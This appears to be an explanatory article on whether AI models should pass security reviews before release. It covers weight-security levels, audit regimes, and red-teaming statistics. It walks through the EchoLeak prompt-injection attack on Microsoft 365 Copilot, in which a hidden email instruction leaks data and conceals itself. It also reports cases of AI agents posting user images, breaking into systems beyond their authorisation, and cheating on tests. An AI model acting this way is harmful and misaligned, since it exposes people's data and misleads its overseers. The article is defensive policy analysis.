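# Should AI Models Pass a Security Review Before Public Release?

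## What a security review of an AI model examines

An AI model is a program that learns from data. What it learns is stored in a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A security review examines a model, or a product built on it, against security requirements. The developer, an independent body, or the state can carry out the review. Some governments require one before the public can use a model, some only ask for one, and others are still debating whether to do either. In this debate, release means making a model available outside the company that developed it, whether to chosen partners, to the public as an online service, or as weights that anyone can download.

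"Security review" can mean any of three quite different examinations, and people arguing about mandatory review may not realize at first that they mean different ones.

### Data, weights and dangerous abilities

A data protection review examines whether the model and the product around it resist attack and protect the data they handle, such as health records, bank details or a company's unpublished accounts. An attacker may use a stolen password, or may hide instructions in an email that the model will read and follow as if its user had written them, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

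A review of weight security examines whether someone could steal the model's weights. Theft harms the developer most directly, but it could also endanger others, because a thief can run the stolen copy on private machines without the developer's filters or monitoring.

A review of abilities examines what the model enables its users to do. The usual worry is breaking into computers, a skill used to repair software as well as to attack it. Models can now find weaknesses well beyond routine software faults. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models from these two US developers separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online. A tester has to find out what the model can do with its safeguards off and how hard the safeguards are to bypass when they are on. Anthropic reported on both for two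 2026 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and judged that breaking their cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Developers treat thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security of the weights and safeguards on deployment as separate components of their safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead groups theft of a model and theft of user data under information security, and gives misuse its own heading, alongside unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction. It is useful to separate the two kinds of theft because different people have to fix the fault. The developer usually keeps the weights, while user data passes through whatever product a bank or a clinic has bought.

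An incident in April 2026 doesn't fit neatly into either half of the review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's account of its own risks, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. They had access to one of those models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, but took no weights and saw no customer data. Unauthorized people could still use a powerful model, which matters to a reviewer assessing the model's abilities but hardly at all to one checking only for stolen files.

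A model can pass two security reviews while a product built on it fails a third. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that reads patient records and drafts letters to family doctors. A software firm built the assistant on a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The model passes both of its reviews because its developer guards the weights well and testers have found that it refuses to help with break-ins. But the assistant fails a data protection review for two reasons. The software firm gave it a single master account for the records database, so a porter who asks about a neighbour gets the neighbour's file. The assistant also reads incoming letters and can send email, so a hidden line in one letter could make it email records to an outside address.

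Suppose the firm fixes all these problems, so that the assistant can see only the record the doctor has open and can no longer send anything. The product now passes. But the developer also sells the same model to the public through another service with weaker filters, where it will write a working hacking tool for anyone who phrases the request cleverly. The model fails a review of its abilities even though the hospital's product is still secure, and a stranger could use that tool against the hospital's own network.

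Brundage and colleagues, writing about auditing, reach much the same view. They say an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Auditing the model does not replace checking how the finished product behaves in a high-risk setting.

### The model and the system built on it

The hospital's assistant is a system that combines a model with the software around it. That software includes the model's standing instructions, the filters on its input and output, the databases and tools it can reach, the user accounts and the logs. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how much a model's setup can matter. According to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, which are programs that detect and stop dangerous requests, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. A reviewer who examined only the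 weights would reach the same conclusion about both, even though the public can use Fable 5 for different things than invited partners can use Mythos 5 for.

A leak can come from the model or from the system around it. A model can repeat passages from its training data or mistake a sentence in a document for an order from its user. A system can give the model an account with too many rights or store conversations where outsiders can read them. The hospital leak requires both kinds of fault, because the model follows the hidden instruction and the system lets it send the email. Fixing either fault would stop that leak, so a report that "the model leaked data" gives little guidance on what to fix.

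Testing only the model can miss faults in the rest of the system. According to ai.rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 all traffic from the vendors who supply Anthropic with human feedback ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A software setting had turned off both the classifiers and the logging of their warnings. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The fault was outside the model, so questioning the model would not have revealed it. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole from one component in isolation an "abstraction error", and they want auditors to also examine the company's hardware, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety.

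### How secure the weights are

The standard vocabulary for weight security comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that weights deserve their own protection because a thief who steals them avoids nearly all of the expense of developing a model. The computing power for training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that someone who already has the weights can run a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). RAND sorts defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

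| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, a programme against insider threats |
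| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND says these benchmarks are a rough guide and not a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A reviewer who certified a company at SL4 would be taking a position in that dispute.

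*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated that no company met SL3 at the time. In the two years since, companies' security has advanced less than their models. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a December Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This objection affects the exact grade more than the main finding. Anthropic's own August report says that sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods of attack are outside the scope of its protections, and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

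Reaching the top level would change how a company works. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, calls for a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept inside it in enclaves, each confined to one building, with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth so that the weights could not get out even if every other defence failed. The target date is 2028 or 2029, because buildings and specialised chips take years to plan.

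Rivals could still copy a model's capabilities or methods even if its weights were perfectly secure. They can train another model on its outputs, a process called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies accuse China-based companies of doing this. Methods are even easier to leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of the methods behind a model.

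### Forms of review, from weakest to strongest

The weakest form is self-declaration, in which the developer examines its own model and publishes the findings. Anthropic's risk reports are an example. The first, from February 2026, describes the company's measures for securing its model weights. The second, from August, lists ten controls on the weights but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is. There may be good reasons to keep such details from attackers, but outside readers have to trust the company about what the redacted caveats say.

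Under a filing duty, the developer must submit documents or test results to an authority before launch. If the authority simply stores them, filing amounts to little more than notice. But filing becomes approval in practice if the authority keeps asking questions and no company dares to launch until it stops.

An independent third party can certify or audit an AI model. Certification checks the product against a fixed standard. An audit, in Brundage and colleagues' use of the term, examines the company more deeply, using non-public information that may include the model's internals, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at higher levels the auditor has to take less on trust. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor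 AAL-4 is feasible yet.

In the strongest form, approval, the developer may not release the product until an authority agrees. Belfield describes how a country might introduce this in stages. Companies would first share the results of their own safety tests, then independent bodies would run tests too, and eventually a regulator would decide whether to authorise deployment, which Belfield calls "release gate regulation". The regulator could also require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before deciding.

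This order ranks reviewers by their power to hold back a release, not by how closely they look. An auditor with weeks of access to a company's internal systems may find far more than a ministry that approves a product based on a summary.

### When a review can take place

A review can take place before a model is trained. Belfield suggests that the largest training runs should undergo a risk assessment, and perhaps need approval, before they start. Most proposals place the review later, at one of several points after the model is finished.

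A review required only at public release misses internal use, which comes first. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic trained and evaluated with no intention of releasing it. Such a model's weights still need protection. RAND lists five settings in which weights must be secured, and three of them (training, research and internal deployment) require no release. A model's abilities can also do damage at this stage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which the company's models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside tester's setup let them onto the internet.

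In a limited preview, the developer gives access only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The developer can watch this small group closely and withdraw access if something goes wrong. A public service is open to everyone, but the model still runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can add filters, keep logs or shut the service down.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and nobody can recall them, and RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies. Users can also remove the filters that a reviewer examined. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) refers to both weaknesses in its title. To prevent harm from such a model, a review must take place before the developer publishes the weights and consider what the model can do after someone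 has tampered with it.

The security of every model in service comes into question again when its developer retrains it, a customer connects it to a new database, or users find new ways to manipulate it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply. Under their proposal, areas that change slowly, such as governance, would get periodic in-depth reviews, a new release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would track whatever changes daily.

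### Five questions for any regime

Security review regimes can be compared by what they examine, which models they cover, when the review takes place, who carries it out, and what power the reviewer has.

Deciding which models to review is difficult. A law can set a threshold for the computing power used in training, and 10^26 arithmetic operations became a common one. Belfield explains that governments would rather regulate by ability, but use computing power as a stand-in because they often learn of an ability only after training or even after launch. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use ability itself, and count any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best as frontier. The US government sets its threshold at a classified level of cyber capability. A rule can also cover every product that handles personal data, which would include the hospital's assistant even if it ran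 on a small, unremarkable model.

In the weakest arrangement, a government can request a review and the developer may decline. Under stronger ones, an authority can publish its findings, impose a fine or order a product off the market after launch. Only an approval requirement keeps a product from the public until the authority approves it.

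## A data leak from an AI assistant, and the argument for mandatory review

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot turned out to have much the same flaw as the imagined hospital assistant. Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Researchers at Aim Security, a security startup, found that an outsider could make Copilot send out a company's confidential data just by emailing one of its employees. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

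### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot can read any email or file that the employee using it can read. When the employee asks a question, the software searches this material for relevant passages and adds them to the text that the model receives. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about company projects that were never in its training data. But the model receives the employee's question, an internal budget and a stranger's email as one text, and it can't reliably tell which words are instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) compares this with an older attack in which intruders slip commands into a database through a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by accepting only input in a strict format, which ordinary language doesn't have.

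The attack began with an email that looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for the assistant. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the search could pick up the email along with internal documents. The model would then follow the instructions and write confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer would load the image automatically, and that request would send the details to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to click anything.

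Microsoft had anticipated such attacks. A classifier screened incoming text for hidden instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list limited which sites images could load from. Aim's researchers found a gap in each defence and combined the gaps. Their email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own report, calls this kind of flaw an "LLM Scope Violation" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind Copilot) and warns that other assistants may have it too. Under a simpler test from the programmer Simon Willison (2025), a system is open to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information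 out.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Aim told SC Media that the flaw scored 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it. Customers largely have to take Microsoft's word for that, because they would have noticed little during an attack. The only known theft was the researchers' demonstration. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a product in use, but they say that the private report and the fix prevented harm.

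Researchers have found other flaws like EchoLeak in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email, but the victim had to click a link. In June 2026 another security company, Varonis, disclosed a flaw that exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Microsoft had patched them between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers, from the team that found EchoLeak, knew of no victims. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

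### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents (models that carry out tasks using software and websites) had posted 53 private images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls the incident the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

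The agents were running in OpenAI's internal training and testing systems, where they had access to images that the company keeps for training, and no outsider tricked them. OpenAI first removes names, contact details and other identifying data, but people familiar with its practices told Reuters that some identifying information may remain. OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images or whether they showed real people, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. This makes the harm from the leak hard to judge.

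### Buyers, bystanders and data that stays leaked

The argument for mandatory review is that buyers cannot tell a secure assistant from an insecure one, so developers earn little by making theirs secure. Much of the harm from a leak falls on people who did not buy the product, and nobody can recall the leaked data. A reviewer could have found the flaw before release, and the review would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. If all of this is true, a government has a good reason to require review.

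The point about buyers comes from economics. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a used-car market where sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Buyers will therefore offer only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and the price buyers will offer. Ross Anderson, a security engineer, applied this reasoning to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Customers won't pay extra for security they can't see, so a company that spends heavily on it may lose out to one that doesn't.

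Copilot's customers were in roughly this position. Even a buyer who read the documentation could have been misled. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that one documented safeguard, a block on outgoing traffic, did not stop the attacks disclosed that December. But Akerlof's seller knows the car is bad, whereas there is no sign that Microsoft knew about EchoLeak before Aim reported it. A software company often knows only how hard it has looked for flaws. Buyers can't see that, so Anderson's conclusion can still hold, though the company may know little more about the flaws than its customers do.

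Learning how an AI service treats its customers' data can take a large experiment. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy login credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders later visited the addresses and used the credentials. A clinic choosing an assistant could not run a test like that, but it could read the results if someone published them. Buyers' ignorance is therefore a good reason to make companies publish security findings, but it does not by itself justify keeping a product off the market.

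The harm to bystanders is a stronger reason to make review mandatory, because giving buyers better information would not remove that harm. The employer buys Copilot, but the emails and files Copilot reads may contain details about customers, patients and job applicants. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories, some of which exposed customer records. Those customers had no say in whether the companies used coding agents. Even a well-informed company might spend too little on preventing such leaks, because other people would bear part of the loss.

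The argument for mandatory review is stronger for an assistant that handles medical records or loan applications than for one that summarises its owner's sales plans, because more of the loss falls on others. EchoLeak also put companies' own project files at risk, but companies already have every reason to protect those. OpenAI's default settings also affected who was exposed. It excludes business data from training unless an administrator opts in, while ordinary ChatGPT users have to opt out. The leaked images came from users who had not opted out.

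Whether anyone can undo a leak depends on the data. OpenAI said it had persuaded hosting companies to remove most of the images and was "working to remove the rest", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*. Removing an image from a website doesn't delete copies that people have already saved. A stolen password, unlike a medical diagnosis, can be changed, but its owner first has to learn of the theft, and EchoLeak would have given the owner almost no sign of one. Microsoft could fix Copilot for every customer at once, but the fix would not have recovered data that had already leaked.

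### Whether a reviewer could have found the flaw

A reviewer in 2024 would have known to look for something like EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* had already described an email attack on the same product, and Willison wrote that similar attacks had appeared in a dozen other products. Aim's researchers found the flaw from outside the company, so a reviewer with their skills plus access to Microsoft's design documents would have had a better starting point.

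Still, even a good test can miss a particular flaw of the kind it is looking for. Microsoft knew about prompt injection and had built defences against it, but researchers kept finding ways past them even after EchoLeak drew attention to the problem. A review might have caught EchoLeak and missed the later flaws. Microsoft also keeps changing Copilot, so a review before its first release could not have covered features added later.

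A reviewer could avoid part of this difficulty by examining the design, because checking Willison's three conditions doesn't require finding a working attack. If an assistant reads private files and strangers' emails and can also make its user's computer contact outside sites, the reviewer could require the developer to remove one of these abilities or separate them. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping external text apart from internal documents and instructing the model to treat the external text as having no authority. They report that Microsoft has since added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work, and acknowledge that this makes Copilot less useful. Someone who answers customers' emails all day would get little help from an assistant that can't read them. The reviewer would have to decide how much usefulness to give up for security, and the developer could reasonably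 disagree.

Review before public release is less suited to the OpenAI leak because it doesn't cover internal use. To catch the fault behind the leak, a reviewer would have had to check which of the company's internal agents could access both user data and the internet.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose that *p* is the chance that a product has a serious flaw, *d* is the chance that review finds it, *L* is the loss to expect if the flaw stays in, and *C* is the cost of review and delay. Review pays if

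*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

A flaw does no damage until someone exploits it, and researchers may find it first, as they did with EchoLeak. So the loss, *L*, is the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw before it is fixed, multiplied by the damage the attack would do. *d* should count only flaws that the developer's own tests would have missed.

The numbers in the table below are invented. Each product has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, review has a 50% chance of finding it, and review and delay together cost $3 million.

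| Invented product | Chance of exploitation before a fix | Damage if exploited | Expected saving from review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant in thousands of companies, repaired centrally | 5% | $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Specialist assistant with few customers, repaired centrally | 5% | $50 million | $250,000 | No |
| The same specialist assistant, installed on customers' own computers | 80% | $50 million | $4 million | Yes |

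For the office assistant, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or $10 million. Suppose its developer would bear a tenth of the damage, and customers and bystanders would bear the rest. Review would save the developer $1 million and cost it $3 million, so the developer would skip it even though society would gain $7 million. A legal requirement could help in such a case. If the developer bore all of the damage, it would have reason to pay for review without a law.

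The result depends heavily on the chance of exploitation, which is also the hardest number to estimate. Review of the office assistant costs more than it saves if that chance is below 1.5%. The researchers who found EchoLeak and its December 2026 successors knew of no real attacks using them, which suggests the chance is low. But attackers are trying similar methods, so an estimate based on 2025 could soon be too low. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them.

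The cost of review is uncertain too. A developer that updates its assistant every month may need many reviews, and each delay costs more if rivals can launch in the meantime. Users also wait longer for improvements, including better security.

### Liability, bug bounties, disclosure and patching

A government could instead make developers liable for the harm their products cause. This would directly address the problem of the developer that bears only a tenth of the damage, and it would let companies choose the cheapest way to prevent leaks. Anderson gives an example from banking. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks became careless, and American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security.

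But to claim damages, a victim has to know about a leak and show where it came from. Someone whose data left through EchoLeak might have learned only that a criminal had it. Liability is weakest for assistants that can leak data without leaving a trace, and for small companies' products that hold very sensitive records. A company with $1 million in assets can't pay for $50 million of damage, so the threat of a judgment larger than its assets gives it little extra reason to be careful.

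Bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws, encourage the kind of outside research that uncovered EchoLeak. In *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*, Diana Kelley, head of information security at Noma Security, told CPO Magazine that voluntary reporting became more effective once companies added clear contact points, response deadlines, legal protection for researchers and public accountability. Bounties are weakest for products that few researchers can access, such as a custom assistant inside a hospital. They would also have done little about OpenAI's training systems, which outsiders had no ordinary way to test.

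Disclosure rules require a company to tell the people affected, a regulator or the public about a flaw or leak. They help buyers compare products and let victims change stolen passwords. The OpenAI incidents suggest why leaving companies to decide when and whom to tell may not be enough. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June 2026. He said OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September in an email to a general government inbox. A rule could set a deadline and name the office to contact. Disclosure rules would help least with products that handle data people cannot change, such as medical histories, and with models that run on users' own machines, where the developer may never learn of a leak.

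Fast patching after release works best for online services like Copilot, because the developer can fix them without waiting for customers to act. Even so, Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and each patch did not rule out later attacks of the same general kind. Patching works least well for software that customers must update themselves and for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

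Despite its repeated flaws, Copilot is therefore not the best example for supporters of mandatory review. Microsoft can afford to pay damages, researchers are keen to test its products, and it can repair them centrally. These alternatives to review are much weaker for a medical-records assistant that a small company installs on each clinic's own computers. The company could not pay for a large leak, few outsiders would test the product, and some clinics would install patches late. But a small company might not be able to afford a $3 million review either. A rule for such products would probably have to begin with a cheaper check, such as whether the assistant can read patient records, read outside messages, and send data out.

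## What security tests before release can and cannot show

Reviewers can tell from an assistant's design that a leak is possible. To learn how easily someone could cause one, they have to attack the assistant or have others attack it, which is called red-teaming. The result depends heavily on how many tries the attackers get and what counts as a success.

### A contest to break AI agents

In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI invited the public to attack 22 models from eight developers, and almost 2,000 people took part. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the competition. Each model worked as an agent with simulated tools in invented settings, such as an assistant with access to medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and competed for $171,800 in prizes by getting agents to break their rules. The four kinds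 of rules barred agents from leaking private information, adopting a goal that conflicted with their instructions, producing forbidden content such as malicious code, or using their tools for forbidden actions. AI systems judged the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

The contest produced about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3%, succeeded. But a participant could make many attempts in one session, and the average success rate per session was 12.7%. For every model, somebody eventually brought about 100% of the targeted behaviours. The same models could therefore pass or fail a law requiring "an attack success rate below 5%", depending on how the rate was calculated. The rate per session is useful for comparing two models, but a hospital facing one persistent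 attacker should care more about whether any attack succeeds.

Attackers succeeded 27.1% of the time when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, as in EchoLeak, but only 5.7% of the time when they typed them into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A review that tested only the chat window would miss most of the danger to a product that reads email.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks from the contest and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With a single try, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked in the contest, so the rates describe a well-equipped attacker and overstate the danger from a casual one. The models are also old now. Zou and colleagues also found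 little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. That finding is more durable than the rates, and it means a developer can't skip the test by assuming that a better model will be safer.

### When a test finds nothing

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when a tester gets a model to do something dangerous, the test shows that the model can do at least that much. The model may be able to do more. A test in which nothing goes wrong shows much less, since the tester may have lacked skill, time or luck.

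Many failed attacks don't rule out a low success rate. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 5%, so a 1% success rate is still barely plausible after 300 failed attacks. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting in, and automated attackers can try far more often.

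The arithmetic also makes the test results look better than they are, because it assumes that real attackers will use the same methods as the tester. Real attackers can study the defence and change their approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that defences which had looked strong in their developers' tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Some of this work can now be automated. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards for many different requests, and it worked against the best-defended systems.

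When a model succeeds in a test, a reviewer has to check how it reached the answer. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. A success with the model's safeguards off also doesn't show that a member of the public could get the same result.

A developer can respond to an inconclusive test by assuming the worst. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but it stepped up testing of its safeguards in case it could. A reviewer with the power to block a release would need a rule for such cases, because tests will often fail to rule out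 a dangerous capability.

### What access and time a reviewer needs

A clean result is more informative when evaluators have more access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, they can send the model prompts and read its answers, but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At the highest level, they can examine all of its internals and retrain it, which may bring out abilities that prompts alone don't reveal.

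Evaluators usually work near the bottom of this scale. They also work fast. AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun them. If evaluators get no access before release, they have to test the public service, where the developer's filters may hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests.

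Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think the lowest level of access may be enough for a minor update. They suggest the highest level for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and for cases where the release decision depends on the result. Under an approval regime, the decision always depends on the result. By their standard, a government that wants to approve frontier models should ask for close to full access, and a week of sending prompts would be a weak basis for approval.

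AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing during a test changes both its measured ability and the field's apparent rate of progress. A reviewer with a small budget could therefore honestly report that a model can't do something that an attacker with a larger budget would soon get it to do.

Developers have reasons to refuse evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, learn how to get past the model's filters, or misuse a version without filters. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues respond that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and escorted visits. Those precautions seem adequate for protecting trade secrets, but they do less to stop the model itself from misbehaving during an evaluation, which had already happened by the summer of 2026.

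### How quickly a finding goes out of date

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reports that Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for a later version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

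AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. By 1 December two models had solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
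|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (well-defended company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
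| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI had expected the UK's hardest cybersecurity test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

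The result is limited because the models ran without their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A company whose security staff respond to alarms would be a harder target. Still, a reviewer's conclusion in April that the best models could sometimes break into a small, poorly protected network would have been badly out of date eight months later.

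Part of the jump comes from how a range is scored. A model that completes each of 32 steps with probability 90% finishes the whole chain only about 3% of the time, while one that completes each step with probability 99% finishes 72% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability per step can therefore greatly raise the completion rate. Tests made up of many separate tasks show a smoother rise. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard tasks, up from 17% for Sol, and neither model solved any in the hardest group, "Elite". A reviewer who saw only the Zero Energy results would think the two models differed enormously in ability, while one who saw only Irregular's hard tasks would think Astra was about twice as good. Both kinds of test are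 useful, but a legal threshold should probably not rest on either one alone.

AISI has also tried to forecast progress by estimating how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first estimate implies slightly less than a threefold increase and the second nearly a sixfold one. A government that based its review schedule on the 2025 estimate would review models too rarely.

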